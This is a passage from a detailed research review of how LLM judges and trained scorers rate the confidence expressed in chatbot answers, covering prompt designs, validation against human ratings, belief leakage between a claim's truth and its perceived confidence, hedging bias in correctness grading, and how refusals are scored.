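A fairer test would use chatbot answers on subjects and from models that none of the scorers had seen in training. The answers should come from normal use and include plain statements, rather than being sentences written to express a given level of confidence. At least five people should rate each answer, and the researchers should keep the answers on which the raters disagree.

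Every scorer should also get the same help matching the human scale. This could mean giving the prompted models the examples that the human raters saw, or setting aside perhaps 50 rated answers to fit a straight line from each scorer's output to the human scale. The results should include both correlations and errors for each kind of text. They should also include the error of a constant guess, to show how much a scorer adds, and the error of one additional human reader, to show how much better it could get.

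Ghafouri and colleagues' tests with a held-out source meet some of these conditions, but they include no short factual answers and predate Tao and colleagues' model. Some 2026 papers build on this work but don't test that model on new ratings. Yeh and colleagues give language models Tao and colleagues' human ratings as examples, to bring the models' scores closer to human perception. Terranova and colleagues adapted the small model to seven languages and found that looking up the most similar rated expressions gave about half the average error. However, they trained and tested both methods on parts of the same dataset.

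## How does an LLM judge score confidence, and how accurate is it?

An LLM judge scores a text by following the instructions in a prompt, so it doesn't need thousands of rated texts for training, and researchers can change what it measures by editing the prompt. Several recent studies of chatbots' honesty about uncertainty use versions of a prompt by Yona and colleagues. These versions differ in what the judge receives, what a high score means and which model does the judging, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

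### From a reply to a number

Scoring the two claims about Barack Obama takes three steps:

1. The judge extracts the assertions, "Barack Obama is an American politician" and "Barack Obama was born in 1961", and leaves out the hedges.
2. The judge receives scoring instructions and some example texts with scores.
3. The judge returns a number from 0 to 1 for each assertion, perhaps 1.0 for the first and 0.4 for the second.

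Yona and colleagues do all of this in one prompt, which includes the question and the full answer. They instruct the judge to rate how likely each assertion is to be true, "judged solely based on the provided answer", and to pay special attention to hedges. The prompt has four examples, all about when a character in the television series *Criminal Minds* becomes a profiler. An answer that begins "I think" gets 0.8. Yona and colleagues also tried asking the judge whether a statement was decisive and using the probability it assigned to a positive answer, but this didn't work as well.

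Liu and colleagues put extraction and scoring in separate prompts. Extraction removes the hedges, so the judge can't score them unless it also receives the original wording. But the scoring prompt has room for only one statement. If that statement is an extracted claim, such as "Barack Obama was born in 1961", the score should be close to 1 however much the reply hedged. Using the whole reply instead gives every claim in it the same score. The paper describes the score as per assertion in one place and per response in another. The difference hardly matters for an answer with a single claim, as long as the judge receives the whole answer.

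### How the prompt changed

Liu and colleagues take their definition of assertiveness from Ghafouri and colleagues, but their scoring prompt uses a scale from 0 to 1. They drop the original prompt's instruction to base the score only on the answer. Their prompt includes eleven scored examples and adds four comparisons between hedges, such as "likely" being more assertive than "probable".

These examples mix two scales. "Joris Delle was probably born in Épinal, France" gets 0.689, close to the probability people associate with "probably". But a sentence saying that biological losses "are likely to play key roles" in evolution gets only 0.267, although people take "likely" to mean a probability of about 0.71. The first score looks like a probability and the second like a rating of how assertive the whole sentence sounds. The judge has to infer which scale applies to a new text.

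One of the examples is misleading because it gives a score of 0.129 to the statement that "There's little chance that anyone other than" the Peruvian writer José María Arguedas directed *Mata*. That is a reasonable probability for "little chance" on its own, but the full sentence expresses high confidence that Arguedas was the director.

*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, from June 2026, uses this prompt almost word for word to score the long series of steps that reasoning models write before they answer. The judge scores each step as a whole, without extracting assertions, and receives 20 texts per request. Yeh and colleagues wrote a different prompt, in which they instruct a group of three judges to assess how confident a sentence sounds without using outside knowledge.

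| Version | Judge | What it scores | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yona and colleagues | Gemini Ultra | Assertions in a full answer | The answer makes the assertion seem likely to be true |
| Liu and colleagues | Gemini-2.0-Flash | A statement | The language is decisive |
| *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* | Gemini-2.5-Flash | A reasoning step | The language is decisive |
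| Yeh and colleagues | Three small open-weight models | A sentence | The tone and wording express confidence |

*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* uses an LLM judge only to identify the epistemic marker in each sentence, then averages the tested model's internal confidence over all sentences with that marker. If the tested model's internal confidence averages 0.9 when it writes "perhaps", then "perhaps" counts as 0.9 for that model. This avoids errors in the judge's scoring, but it measures how the tested model uses the word, and a human reader may still take "perhaps" to mean 0.5.

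### Tests on short answers

Liu and colleagues tested seven language models as judges, with several versions of the prompt. They took 300 model answers to factual questions, rewrote each to include a phrase from the University of Illinois survey, and compared each judge's scores with the survey's average for each phrase. Gemini-2.0-Flash with the new prompt did best, with a Pearson correlation of 0.665 and a Spearman correlation of 0.643. The original setup from Yona and colleagues had correlations of 0.210 and 0.063.

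With 300 answers, the margin of error for the 0.665 is about 0.06. Picking the best of many combinations probably inflated the 0.665 a little, but not enough to explain the gap between the two setups.

The correlation of 0.210 is still surprising, because Yona and colleagues found that their judge generally agreed with the same survey. They used Gemini Ultra, which wasn't one of the seven models in the later test. They also compared the judge's average score for each phrase with the range of human answers. Averaging hides errors on individual answers, and those errors lower the correlation in the later test.

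Negative phrases may be another reason. Eight of the survey's 17 phrases, such as "unlikely" and "almost no chance", mean that something is probably false. For the answer "It's highly unlikely that Rob Reiner wrote it", a judge could give 0.1 to the claim that Reiner wrote it or 0.9 to the claim that he didn't. Both scores are reasonable, but only the first matches the survey. If all 17 phrases were equally common in the test, a judge that interpreted every phrase perfectly but scored the negative claim for these eight would have a correlation of about −0.28.

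The negative phrases also make it easy to get a high correlation. A program that gave the eight negative phrases 0.2 and the other nine 0.7 would have a correlation of 0.94 with the survey averages, even though it would score "almost certain" and "about even" the same.

*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* reports a correlation of 0.884 for Gemini-2.5-Flash on 300 newly generated short answers with the same survey phrases. This is much higher than 0.665, but lower than the two-score program would get. The result shows that the judge can usually tell whether a phrase presents a claim as likely or unlikely. It is weaker evidence that the judge can tell "probably" from "almost certain". That distinction matters more for chatbots, because they usually offer answers that they rate as likely.

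Neither study had people rate the test answers. The reference score for an answer with "probably" was the survey's average for "probably", which came from a question about rain. A word list with the 17 averages would correlate perfectly with these scores, so the test can't show whether a judge is better than a word list. The test also rewards a judge for giving 0.129 to any sentence with "little chance", even a confident one like the sentence about Arguedas.

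### The prompt contains some of the answers

Four of the example scores in the prompt match averages from the survey that Liu and colleagues used to test that prompt. They list the averages in the same paper, in a prompt for teaching models to hedge.

| Phrase | Score in the judge's prompt | Survey average |
|---|---|---|
| Little chance | 0.129 | 0.129 |
| We doubt | 0.224 | 0.224 |
| About even | 0.506 | 0.507 |
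| Probably | 0.689 | 0.687 |

This is almost certainly deliberate. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, which shares two authors with the earlier paper, describes the example scores as "derived from systematic studies of human-perceived decisiveness".

The prompt's four comparisons between hedges also follow the order of the survey averages. For example, the prompt ranks "likely" above "probable". Both have a median of 70% in the University of Illinois results, but their averages are 70.9% and 67.6%. The examples and comparisons together cover 12 of the survey's 17 phrases.

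Giving a judge human ratings as examples is a sensible way to bring its scores closer to those of human readers, but testing it on the same phrases doesn't measure how well it scores new ones. The comparison between 0.665 and 0.210 is therefore biased towards the new prompt. A program that copied the four scores from the prompt and gave every other phrase 0.5 would have a correlation of about 0.39, nearly twice that of the original setup.

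The 0.884 figure has the same weakness, because Gemini-2.5-Flash received the same examples. Both figures probably overstate how well the judges would do on unfamiliar hedges, though the overall correlations aren't enough to tell by how much. The overlap doesn't explain why the newer judge did better than the older one, since both were given the same examples.

The researchers could report separate results for the five phrases that aren't in the prompt: "highly likely", "we believe", "better than even", "improbable" and "almost no chance". Even better, they could test phrases that chatbots often use, such as "I think" or "if I recall correctly", and have people rate the complete answers.

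### Why longer texts are harder

Judges can be tested on the longer texts from Ghafouri and colleagues, which people rated directly. Liu and colleagues found a Pearson correlation of 0.680 between their judge's scores and the human ratings of 800 texts. In the June 2026 study, Gemini-2.5-Flash reached 0.629 on 759 texts, slightly lower than Liu and colleagues' judge, although it had done much better on short answers.

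Some of the prompt's examples seem to come from this collection too. One asks readers whether they are open to changing their view, and another complains about someone who "lives in a fact-free world". Even if several examples were in the test, a few texts out of 800 could hardly change the correlation.

A short test answer contains one known hedge, while a long text can contain many claims with different degrees of confidence. Take this invented comment:

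"The new tax is a disaster. It may raise some money, but I doubt it will last, and everyone in this town knows it."

The comment has two hedges, "may" and "I doubt", but most readers would find it assertive. The judge's score depends on how much weight it gives the opening and the last clause, and human coders may weigh them differently. Sarcasm, capital letters and questions can also affect how assertive a text sounds without changing the probability of any claim.

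The reference ratings are also less stable than the survey averages. If only three of the 14 coders rated each text, a perfect judge would have an expected correlation of about 0.70. If all 14 did, the correlation could reach about 0.96. Correlations of 0.63 and 0.68 are close to the best possible result in the first case but well below it in the second.

The Gemini-2.5-Flash judge had a typical error of about 0.19 on the scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.24 for always giving the average rating. Its score for a single long text could easily be 0.2 too high or too low.

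None of this directly tests the judge on a model's reasoning, which the June 2026 study used it to score. A reasoning step like "Wait, that can't be right, let me check the second equation again" sounds doubtful about an earlier step and firm about what to do next. The short answers and the longer arguments and comments don't closely resemble this, so the published correlations may not apply to reasoning.

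### One text at a time or twenty

*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* compares having the judge score one text per request with having it score texts in batches of 20, using the same prompt. The researchers tested Gemini-2.5-Flash and Flash-Lite, a smaller and cheaper model.

| Judge and method | Short answers: Pearson | Short answers: typical error | Longer texts: Pearson | Longer texts: typical error |
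|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash, one at a time | 0.872 | 0.14 | 0.617 | 0.21 |
| Flash, batches of 20 | 0.884 | 0.14 | 0.629 | 0.19 |
| Flash-Lite, one at a time | 0.436 | 0.33 | 0.599 | 0.21 |
| Flash-Lite, batches of 20 | 0.827 | 0.17 | 0.494 | 0.20 |

Batching made little difference to Flash, but it nearly doubled Flash-Lite's correlation on short answers. When Flash-Lite scored them one at a time, its typical error was 0.33, worse than the roughly 0.30 from always giving the average score. It must have made some very large errors, perhaps by scoring phrases like "highly unlikely" as highly assertive.

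Scoring several answers in the same request may help the judge interpret the scale, because it can compare phrases such as "almost certain", "probably" and "almost no chance".

On the longer texts, however, batching lowered Flash-Lite's correlation from 0.599 to 0.494. A small model may have trouble keeping twenty long texts separate. Flash-Lite's typical error also fell slightly, so a researcher who looked only at errors would think batching had helped.

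A text's score may also depend on the other 19 texts in its batch. "I think it's Lima" could score higher among wild guesses than among firm answers. Batching each chatbot's answers separately could therefore hide a real difference between chatbots. Mixing their answers at random would prevent that, and rescoring some of them in different batches would show how large the effect is.

Flash-Lite's results show that a validation result applies only to the combination of model, prompt, batch size and type of text that the researchers tested. They don't show that small models are bad judges or that batching is good. If someone used the same prompt with Flash-Lite to score short answers one at a time, the 0.884 for Flash would be almost useless for predicting their results.

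### Using several judges

Yeh and colleagues use three small models, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to stand in for a group of human readers. Each model scores a sentence three times on a scale from 0 to 100. The prompt lists hedges and other expressions with the mean and standard deviation of their human ratings, from the dataset by Tao and colleagues.

The researchers turn the nine scores into a Beta distribution. For example, the three models might return these scores for "I believe it's Lima":

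| Judge | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 70, 70, 75 | 72 |
| Llama | 60, 65, 60 | 62 |
| Mistral | 80, 85, 80 | 82 |

The overall mean is 0.72 and the standard deviation is 0.09, which is roughly a Beta(17, 7) distribution. Averaging doesn't remove errors shared by all three models, which might well have some in common because they all receive the same list of human ratings.

On the human-rated dataset, the group's scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.845 (Pearson) and 0.854 (Spearman). People rated complete expressions in this dataset, so the test is closer to the actual task than one that uses survey averages for single phrases. But the hedges in the prompt come from the same dataset, which could inflate the result in the same way as the Illinois survey scores did. Tao and colleagues' screening had also made these ratings unusually easy to predict.

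These correlations don't show whether the spread of the nine scores matches the spread among human readers. In the example, most of the spread comes from differences between the models, which may be unrelated to why people disagree about "I believe". If the three models gave similar scores to a phrase that people disagree about, the distribution would be too narrow.

The method can also produce a wider distribution when the scores all agree than when they differ. If all nine scores are the same, their variance is zero and the usual formula for the Beta distribution doesn't work, so Yeh and colleagues set α + β to the number of scores. Nine scores of 70 would give Beta(6.3, 2.7), with a standard deviation of about 0.14. This is wider than the distribution for the differing scores in the table.

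The same group of models assigns confidence levels to the hedges used to rewrite chatbot answers and then judges the rewritten answers. If the models consistently misinterpret a hedge, they will judge the rewritten answer to have the intended level of confidence even if human readers disagree. Human ratings of the rewritten answers would catch this error.

### Cost, repeatability and retired models

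Scoring short texts in batches greatly reduces the input, because most of what a judge processes is the prompt. The scoring prompt by Liu and colleagues is a little over 400 words long, so scoring 20 ten-word answers one at a time takes about 8,500 words of input, while scoring them in one batch takes about 600. The savings are smaller for long texts, where the prompt is a smaller part of the input.

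The judge may still be a small part of the cost of a faithfulness study. Scoring expressed confidence only requires extracting the assertions and rating them, while estimating internal confidence from 20 repeated answers requires comparing each answer with every assertion. Batching matters more for reasoning models, whose output can contain many steps to score. A small trained model like Tao and colleagues' is cheaper than a judge in either case.

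A trained scorer normally gives the same text the same score every time, but an LLM judge may not, because language models choose each word with some randomness. Researchers can control this randomness through the model's settings. Liu and colleagues used the default settings. For the reasoning steps, the June 2026 researchers restricted the judge to the most probable words, which should make its scores more repeatable. Scoring a few hundred texts twice and reporting how far the scores differ would test this directly.

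Averaging scores over many answers cancels out most random variation, but not consistent errors. If a judge always scores "probably" 0.1 too low, averaging over 1,000 answers that use the word won't correct that.

A new judge can introduce this kind of consistent difference. The June 2026 researchers switched to Gemini-2.5-Flash because Google was retiring Gemini-2.0-Flash. They checked the new judge against human ratings, but two judges can correlate equally well with those ratings even if one always scores 0.1 higher than the other. A chatbot may therefore score as more confident than last year's only because the judge changed.

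To separate the two, researchers can score the same few hundred texts with both judges while both are available. They can also publish the texts with the old scores, so that others can compare later judges. Open-weight models avoid the problem because anyone can keep a copy and run it again. Liu and colleagues got poor results from large open models in early experiments, but the three small models that Yeh and colleagues used did well. The two studies used different prompts and tests, so it isn't clear whether the models themselves had become better judges.

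## Do LLM judges confuse how a claim sounds with whether it is true?

"I think the capital of Peru is Lima" and "I think the capital of Peru is Cusco" express the same confidence, but an LLM judge may rate the first as more confident because it has learned that the capital is Lima. This error, called belief leakage, is easy to miss because most validation studies compare a judge's scores with human ratings and don't compare its scores for true and false claims.

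The wording of the prompt may make a judge more likely to let its view of whether a claim is true affect its rating of how confident the claim sounds. Yona and colleagues ask how likely an assertion is to be true, which gives the judge more reason to consider the facts than Liu and colleagues' question about how assertive the language is.

In an example from June 2024, Belem and colleagues asked ChatGPT for headlines for two passages with the same structure, each reporting that scientists believed a claim was "probable". ChatGPT wrote that scientists "conclude" that human activities are the main driver of climate change. When the claim was that early vaccination raises the risk of autism, it wrote that a study "suggests" a "possible link". When asked separately, ChatGPT agreed with the climate claim and disagreed with the vaccine claim.

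### True and false statements with the same wording

Belem and colleagues measured the effect with sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets." Each sentence combined a speaker's name, a statement and one of 14 phrases, from "highly unlikely" to "almost certain". Participants rated how probable the speaker considered the statement, on a scale from 0 to 100 in steps of five.

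The researchers wrote 60 statements that an outsider couldn't check, like the one about Maria's boss. They wrote another 60 from 30 easy trivia questions, with one true and one false statement per question. For example, they paired "Water's chemical formula is H2O" with "carbon monoxide's chemical formula is H2O". In the United States, 94 people rated the uncheckable statements and 89 others rated the checkable ones. Ten language models answered the same kinds of rating questions.

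The main measure was proportional agreement, the percentage of people's answers for a phrase that match a given answer. The comparison always used people's answers about uncheckable statements, where they had little reason to bring in their own opinions. Always giving the most common answer would score 27.6% on average.

| | Uncheckable statements | Checkable statements |
|---|---|---|
| Individual people | 17.6 | 16.7 |
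| Gemini | 25.4 | 21.3 |
| GPT-4 | 24.4 | 22.1 |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 23.6 | 18.9 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 21.8 | 18.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 21.8 | 15.2 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 19.7 | 15.3 |
| GPT-4o | 18.9 | 15.2 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 17.8 | 10.1 |
| OLMo (7B) | 11.1 | 7.6 |
| Gemma (2B) | 8.1 | 5.3 |

On uncheckable statements, seven of the ten models matched the group better than individual people typically did. Every model did worse on checkable statements, dropping 4.3 points on average, compared with 0.9 for people.

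The gap between true and false statements is more direct evidence of leakage. For the six models with the highest agreement, the average answer was 7.0 points lower when the statement was false. Belem and colleagues describe the gap for people as much smaller, but show it only in a chart.

The figure of 7.0 may be too low. The researchers repeated the test with 400 statements from school science questions, and every model except Gemma had a gap of between 5.9 points and the 17.3 points of Llama 3 (70B). The average for the six models on these statements must therefore have been at least 7.8. But the researchers describe the gaps in the repeat as smaller than the original ones, so either that description or at least one of the figures must be wrong. The original test also used only each model's most probable answer. When the researchers took the probabilities of other answers into account,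 the gaps were 11.4 points for GPT-4o, 11.7 for GPT-4 and 27.9 for ChatGPT.

The worked examples in the prompt could have encouraged the effect, because they paired "impossible" with a false statement and "certain" with a true one. But when the researchers changed which examples were true for three of the models, the answers shifted by only about one to three points on average.

### Why "possible" leaks most

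The gap was 49.5 points for "possible" but only about 5.7 for "uncertain". A rough model of leakage helps to compare them:

score = (1 − w) × confidence from the wording + w × the judge's own belief

If a judge's score is a weighted average of its belief and the wording score, with weight w on belief, and its belief is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one, then the gap between the two statements' scores is w. With a gap of 0.07 and a wording score of 0.6, the true statement would score 0.63 and the false one 0.56. For "possible", w would be about 0.5, so the judge's belief would count as much as the wording.

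"Possible" may leave more room for this confusion because it is so vague about probability. Ulmer and colleagues report that people use and interpret it for probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. With such a wide range, a model may choose a number close to the probability it would give the claim itself. Testing judges only on "almost certain" or "highly unlikely" could therefore miss much of the problem.

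A judge's score for how confident a claim sounds can shift up or down depending on whether the judge treats the claim as true, and the judge may be wrong. Belem and colleagues used easy facts so that the models would classify them correctly. They checked this for four models, and GPT-4 correctly classified all of the true statements and 93% of the false ones. A chatbot's errors are often harder to spot, and a judge that makes the same mistake as the chatbot might raise the score of a wrong answer. A judge from the same model family may be especially likely to do this, but the study didn't test it.

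### Newer models

These results are for models from 2024, and nobody appears to have published a direct repeat on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest study is *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* by Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), who asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to assign a number to each of 11 words and phrases ten times.

On average, the models ranked the phrases in the same order as people did and gave similar numbers for most of them. "Possible" was again the exception, averaging about 51 for the models and 37 for people. But Petridis and colleagues deliberately presented the phrases without any statements, so there was no claim whose truth could affect the models' scores. A model could match people perfectly on this test and still score "It's possible that the capital is Lima" higher than the same sentence with Cusco in place of Lima.

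### When judges grade correctness

A judge can also make the reverse mistake and treat doubtful wording as evidence that an answer is wrong. This matters when researchers use a judge to grade answers as correct or incorrect, or to choose the better of two. Calibration studies need both correctness grades and confidence scores, so either mistake can affect their results.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, took 2,000 answers to factual questions and had GPT-4o add a hedge or a booster to each. The judges were given the question, the reference answer and the chatbot's answer, and had to say whether the chatbot was right. The table shows how often the judges accepted 844 GPT-4 answers that human graders had marked correct.

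| Judge | No marker | Booster | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 91.7% | 91.4% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

All five judges accepted fewer correct answers when those answers contained a hedge. The paper's separate results for the two sets of questions show that its main table swaps GPT-4-turbo's figures for correct and incorrect answers. The figures above correct this. The paper's description of GPT-4-turbo as an exception that tended to prefer answers with markers therefore seems to be a mistake.

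Boosters also lowered acceptance slightly, so these judges didn't simply reward confidence. They did best with plain statements.

Some of the hedges may have looked like refusals or denials. "I cannot provide a definitive answer", "I don't know" and "seems unlikely" made up about 21% of the hedges in the test. But human judges were almost as accurate on hedged answers (87.0%) as on plain and boosted ones (87.3%). Nine people graded 100 answers each, with three people for each version. These results rule out a drop as large as GPT-4o's, but not a three-point drop like GPT-4-turbo's.

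Lee and colleagues also had judges choose between answers from a stronger and a weaker GPT model. Llama-3-70B chose the stronger model's answers 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% of the time after the researchers added hedges to them. Either, both or neither of the answers could be correct, so the drop doesn't show how often the judge chose a wrong answer over a correct one.

### A penalty that mostly disappeared

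Datta and Baitalik (2026), in *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, expected to find the same penalty in other languages. They had GPT-4o-mini judge short answers in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish, a Hindi-English mix. In a pilot with five questions, the judge accepted 95% of correct assertive answers but only 60% of correct hedged ones. The design implies 20 answers of each kind, so the judge accepted 19 assertive answers and 12 hedged ones.

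When they read the errors, they found that some Hindi templates were unnatural or ambiguous. They rewrote the templates and expanded the test to 320 questions and 5,120 answers. The judge accepted 99.84% of correct assertive answers and 99.92% of correct hedged ones, so the pilot's large penalty did not recur. The questions had also changed, so the templates may not explain the whole difference.

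The judge still preferred assertive answers when comparing two. The table shows results for 1,280 comparisons of each type, in which the judge had to choose the more correct answer or declare a tie.

| Answers compared | Assertive preferred | Hedged preferred | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 1,276 | 0 | 4 |
| Both incorrect | 116 | 30 | 1,134 |
| Hedged correct, assertive incorrect | 2 | 1,277 | 1 |

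The judge could recognise ties, since it declared 1,134 of them when both answers were wrong. But when both were correct, it almost always chose the assertive one. This preference hardly ever led it to choose a wrong answer over a correct one.

The judge may have preferred the assertive version because it more closely matched the accepted answer in the prompt, which had no hedge. People might also prefer a firm correct answer to a hesitant one, but the study has no human ratings for comparison. It also tested only one judge, on very short answers. Datta and Baitalik therefore don't claim that judges are biased against hedging in general. Their results suggest grading answers one at a time when checking whether they are correct, at least for short factual answers.

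### Testing a judge for belief leakage

Researchers can check a confidence judge by changing the claim while keeping the wording that expresses confidence. If a chatbot answers "I'm fairly sure the capital of Peru is Lima," they can keep "I'm fairly sure" and change the claim that follows.

| Method | What the judge receives |
|---|---|
| Swap the content | I'm fairly sure the capital of Peru is Cusco. |
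| Mask the content | I'm fairly sure the [A] of [B] is [C]. |
| Name a speaker | Maria is fairly sure the capital of Peru is Lima. How sure is she? |
| Invent the fact | I'm fairly sure the capital of Veltoria is Marn. |

Swapping the content is the most direct test, and the study by Belem and colleagues shows it can detect leakage. It doesn't need many examples. If the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of 0.15 across pairs, 200 pairs give a margin of error of about 0.02, small enough to detect a gap of 0.07. Researchers should report each phrase separately, because an average could hide a large gap for "possible". They should also ask the judge in a separate request whether each claim is true, because the swap can't detect leakage if the judge doesn't know the answer.

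The same swap could correct the judge's preference for the true answer. Averaging the scores for Lima and Cusco would cancel much of this preference, but it would require twice as many judgments and pull scores towards the middle. This correction still needs testing against human ratings.

Masking removes most of what the judge could recognise. Its most extreme form ignores everything in an answer except the markers. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a table that gives 115 markers values based on an average of 336 human ratings each. An answer's score is the average of its markers' values, so it can depend on whether the claim is true only if the chatbot chose different markers for true and false claims.

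In seven of eight tests, the table's scores distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones better than chance, so the markers can be informative even without the claim. But this doesn't show that scores for masked text match human readers' judgments, and the table has the usual weaknesses of a word list. Masking the claim would also hide any doubt expressed within it, as when an answer places a plot point "in either the first or second episode".

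VOCAL, another method from Duan and colleagues, replaces the human values for markers with values learned from whether the answers were correct. If each answer had one marker and 80% of the answers with "possible" were right, the best value for "possible" would be about 0.8, before an adjustment that gives similar markers similar values. The learned values may help predict errors, but because they are deliberately based on correctness, they no longer measure how confident a word sounds.

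Naming a speaker makes it clearer whose confidence the judge should report. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models can tell belief, knowledge and fact apart. On its leaderboard, accuracy was 80.7% on tasks about another person's beliefs but only 54.4% on tasks about first-person beliefs. Science Media Centre Spain reports that the published version covered 24 models. The most recent were over 90% accurate at telling true from false but still had trouble with sentences that began "I believe that".

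This suggests that "Maria is fairly sure" may be safer than "I'm fairly sure". However, these tasks didn't ask for confidence scores. Every sentence in the study by Belem and colleagues named a speaker, and the gap between true and false statements remained, so naming a speaker may reduce leakage but is unlikely to remove it.

Invented facts prevent the judge from relying on a known answer. All ten models agreed with people more on uncheckable statements than on checkable ones, which supports using invented facts to test how a judge interprets a phrase. But good results on them don't show that the judge will ignore what it has learned when it scores real answers. The invented claims should also be equally believable, since "The capital of Veltoria has nine million moons" would probably get a lower score than a claim about the capital's name.

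Telling the judge to ignore outside knowledge is the easiest remedy. Tao and colleagues do this in one of their prompts, but they didn't compare true and false claims. All of their test sentences were based on correct answers, so the judge may have scored hesitant answers as more confident because it knew they were correct, and the test couldn't have detected this. Lee and colleagues tried a similar remedy with judges of correctness, warning them that hedges and boosters "may be deceiving". The warning reduced the effect of these markers but didn't eliminate it, and neither did asking the judges to reason step by step.

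## How should refusals, plain statements and long answers be scored?

Most of the tests described so far use one sentence with one answer and one hedge. But chatbots also decline to answer, answer without indicating how sure they are, and write long replies in which some claims are stated more firmly than others. Researchers who build scorers must decide how to handle each case, and they have made opposite choices about refusals.

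### "I don't know"

Two very similar published prompts contain the same example reply, "I don't know which episode you're referring to." Yona and colleagues tell their judge to give it 1.0, the highest possible score, while Ji and colleagues tell theirs to give it 0.0.

| Source | Score for a refusal |
|---|---|
| Yona and colleagues | 1.0 |
| *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, in a prompt adapted from Liu and colleagues | The maximum |
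| Ji and colleagues | 0.0 |
| Tao and colleagues, in instructions to human raters | 0 out of 100 |
| Yeh and colleagues | Towards 100 if the reply firmly states that there isn't enough information, otherwise towards 0 |

The 1.0 rule treats a refusal as a reply with no claim for a hedge to weaken. Yona and colleagues drop refusals from their results, because a reply without an answer has no decisiveness to compare with the model's internal confidence. The 1.0 is therefore only a placeholder, but it could mislead anyone who copies the prompt and keeps the refusals. The method also counts a refusal as compatible with any other answer, so if refusals were kept, a model that refused every question would score 1 for both internal and expressed confidence and have perfect faithfulness.

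The 0.0 rule follows from the listener-based definition that Ji and colleagues use, because "I don't know" gives a listener no reason to believe any particular answer. Strictly, though, the definition assigns a probability to an answer, and a refusal doesn't contain one.

This rule causes a different problem when internal confidence is measured by agreement among repeated answers. Ji and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 which TV creatures ate Blue String Pudding, and all ten sampled replies were refusals. Perfect agreement normally indicates a confident model, but the wording of these replies expressed the greatest possible doubt. A faithfulness formula would therefore give them the worst possible score, even though Ji and colleagues don't consider this a real mismatch, because the refusals correctly reflected the model's lack of knowledge.

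Some raters in the study by Tao and colleagues scored refusals 100 instead of the required 0. Tao and colleagues treat this as a failure to follow instructions, but some of these raters may have been responding to how firmly the chatbot refused. Because the instructions fixed the score in advance, the ratings can't show how confident a refusal sounds to an ordinary reader.

Yeh and colleagues' rule probably reflects one of their test sets, SQuAD 2.0, which includes questions that the accompanying passage doesn't answer. For such questions, "The passage doesn't give a date" is a claim that can be right or wrong, and a writer can be sure of it. Separating this from "I don't know" makes sense, but the prompt leaves the judge to decide unclear cases such as "I can't determine that from the information provided", which is both a firm statement about the evidence and an abstention.

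### What the choice does to the results

Even a few refusals can dominate an error score. The test set from Tao and colleagues has 1,622 items, and 11 of them are meant to express complete uncertainty. If all 11 are refusals with a reference score of 0, a scorer that gives them 100 has a squared error of 10,000 on each. This adds 11 × 10,000 / 1,622, or about 68, to the mean squared error, which is more than the best small model's error of 50.7 on the whole test.

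The 1.0 rule for refusals may have affected a published comparison. In the test by Tao and colleagues, GPT-5's mean squared error was about 95 higher with the prompt from Yona and colleagues, which includes the rule, than with a direct request for a score. The rule could explain about 70% of that difference. If so, the comparison is weaker evidence of how well either prompt handles hedges.

The scoring rule for refusals matters more when models refuse often. On PopQA, a set of questions about people and works that are often obscure, Ji and colleagues found that the model's most likely reply was an abstention for 55.9% of the questions. Scoring those replies 1 instead of 0 would raise the average expressed confidence by 0.56. On the easier TriviaQA questions, the share was 8.1%.

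Dropping refusals avoids having to score them 0 or 1, but it changes which answers researchers compare. Ji and colleagues altered the internal activity of Mistral-7B to make it express more doubt when its repeated answers varied in meaning. On PopQA, this mostly turned wrong answers into refusals.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 26.4% | 23.9% |
| Wrong | 58.2% | 32.5% |
| Refused | 15.4% | 43.6% |
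| Correct, as a share of answers given | 31% | 42% |

Avoiding so many wrong answers is a benefit. But dropping the refusals would raise measured accuracy by 11 points, even though the model answered slightly fewer questions correctly. Any change in average expressed confidence would be just as ambiguous, because the remaining answers cover different questions. The same problem can affect comparisons between prompts. In the study by Yona and colleagues, the share of refusals rose from 1% with an ordinary prompt to 10% with an instruction to hedge.

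Tao and colleagues drop refusals when they calculate calibration error (ECE) but count them as zero confidence for the AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model refuses four of ten questions and answers the other six in equally firm language, getting three right and three wrong. The AUROC for the six answers is 0.5, because the wording doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Counting the four refusals as incorrect answers with zero confidence raises it to 0.79. The increase reflects the model's ability to refuse when it should, which is useful, but it isn't evidence that the model hedges well.

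Refusals are best labeled separately, with the refusal rate reported next to the confidence scores. Researchers can then compare two models on the questions both answered. They can score a statement such as "The passage doesn't give a date" as an ordinary assertion.

### Plain statements

Most scorers treat a claim without any marker as fully confident. Yeh and colleagues tell their judges to score unhedged text and short, decisive answers towards 100, and *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* scores "The answer is 100." as 1.0 in its prompt.

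The best support for this is Zhou and colleagues' trivia game, in which readers relied on plain openings almost as often as on boosted ones. Zhou and colleagues conclude that people take the absence of markers as a sign of certainty. But relying on an answer is a yes-or-no decision, so a reader who accepts anything that sounds at least 70% sure will treat answers that sound 80% and 95% sure the same way.

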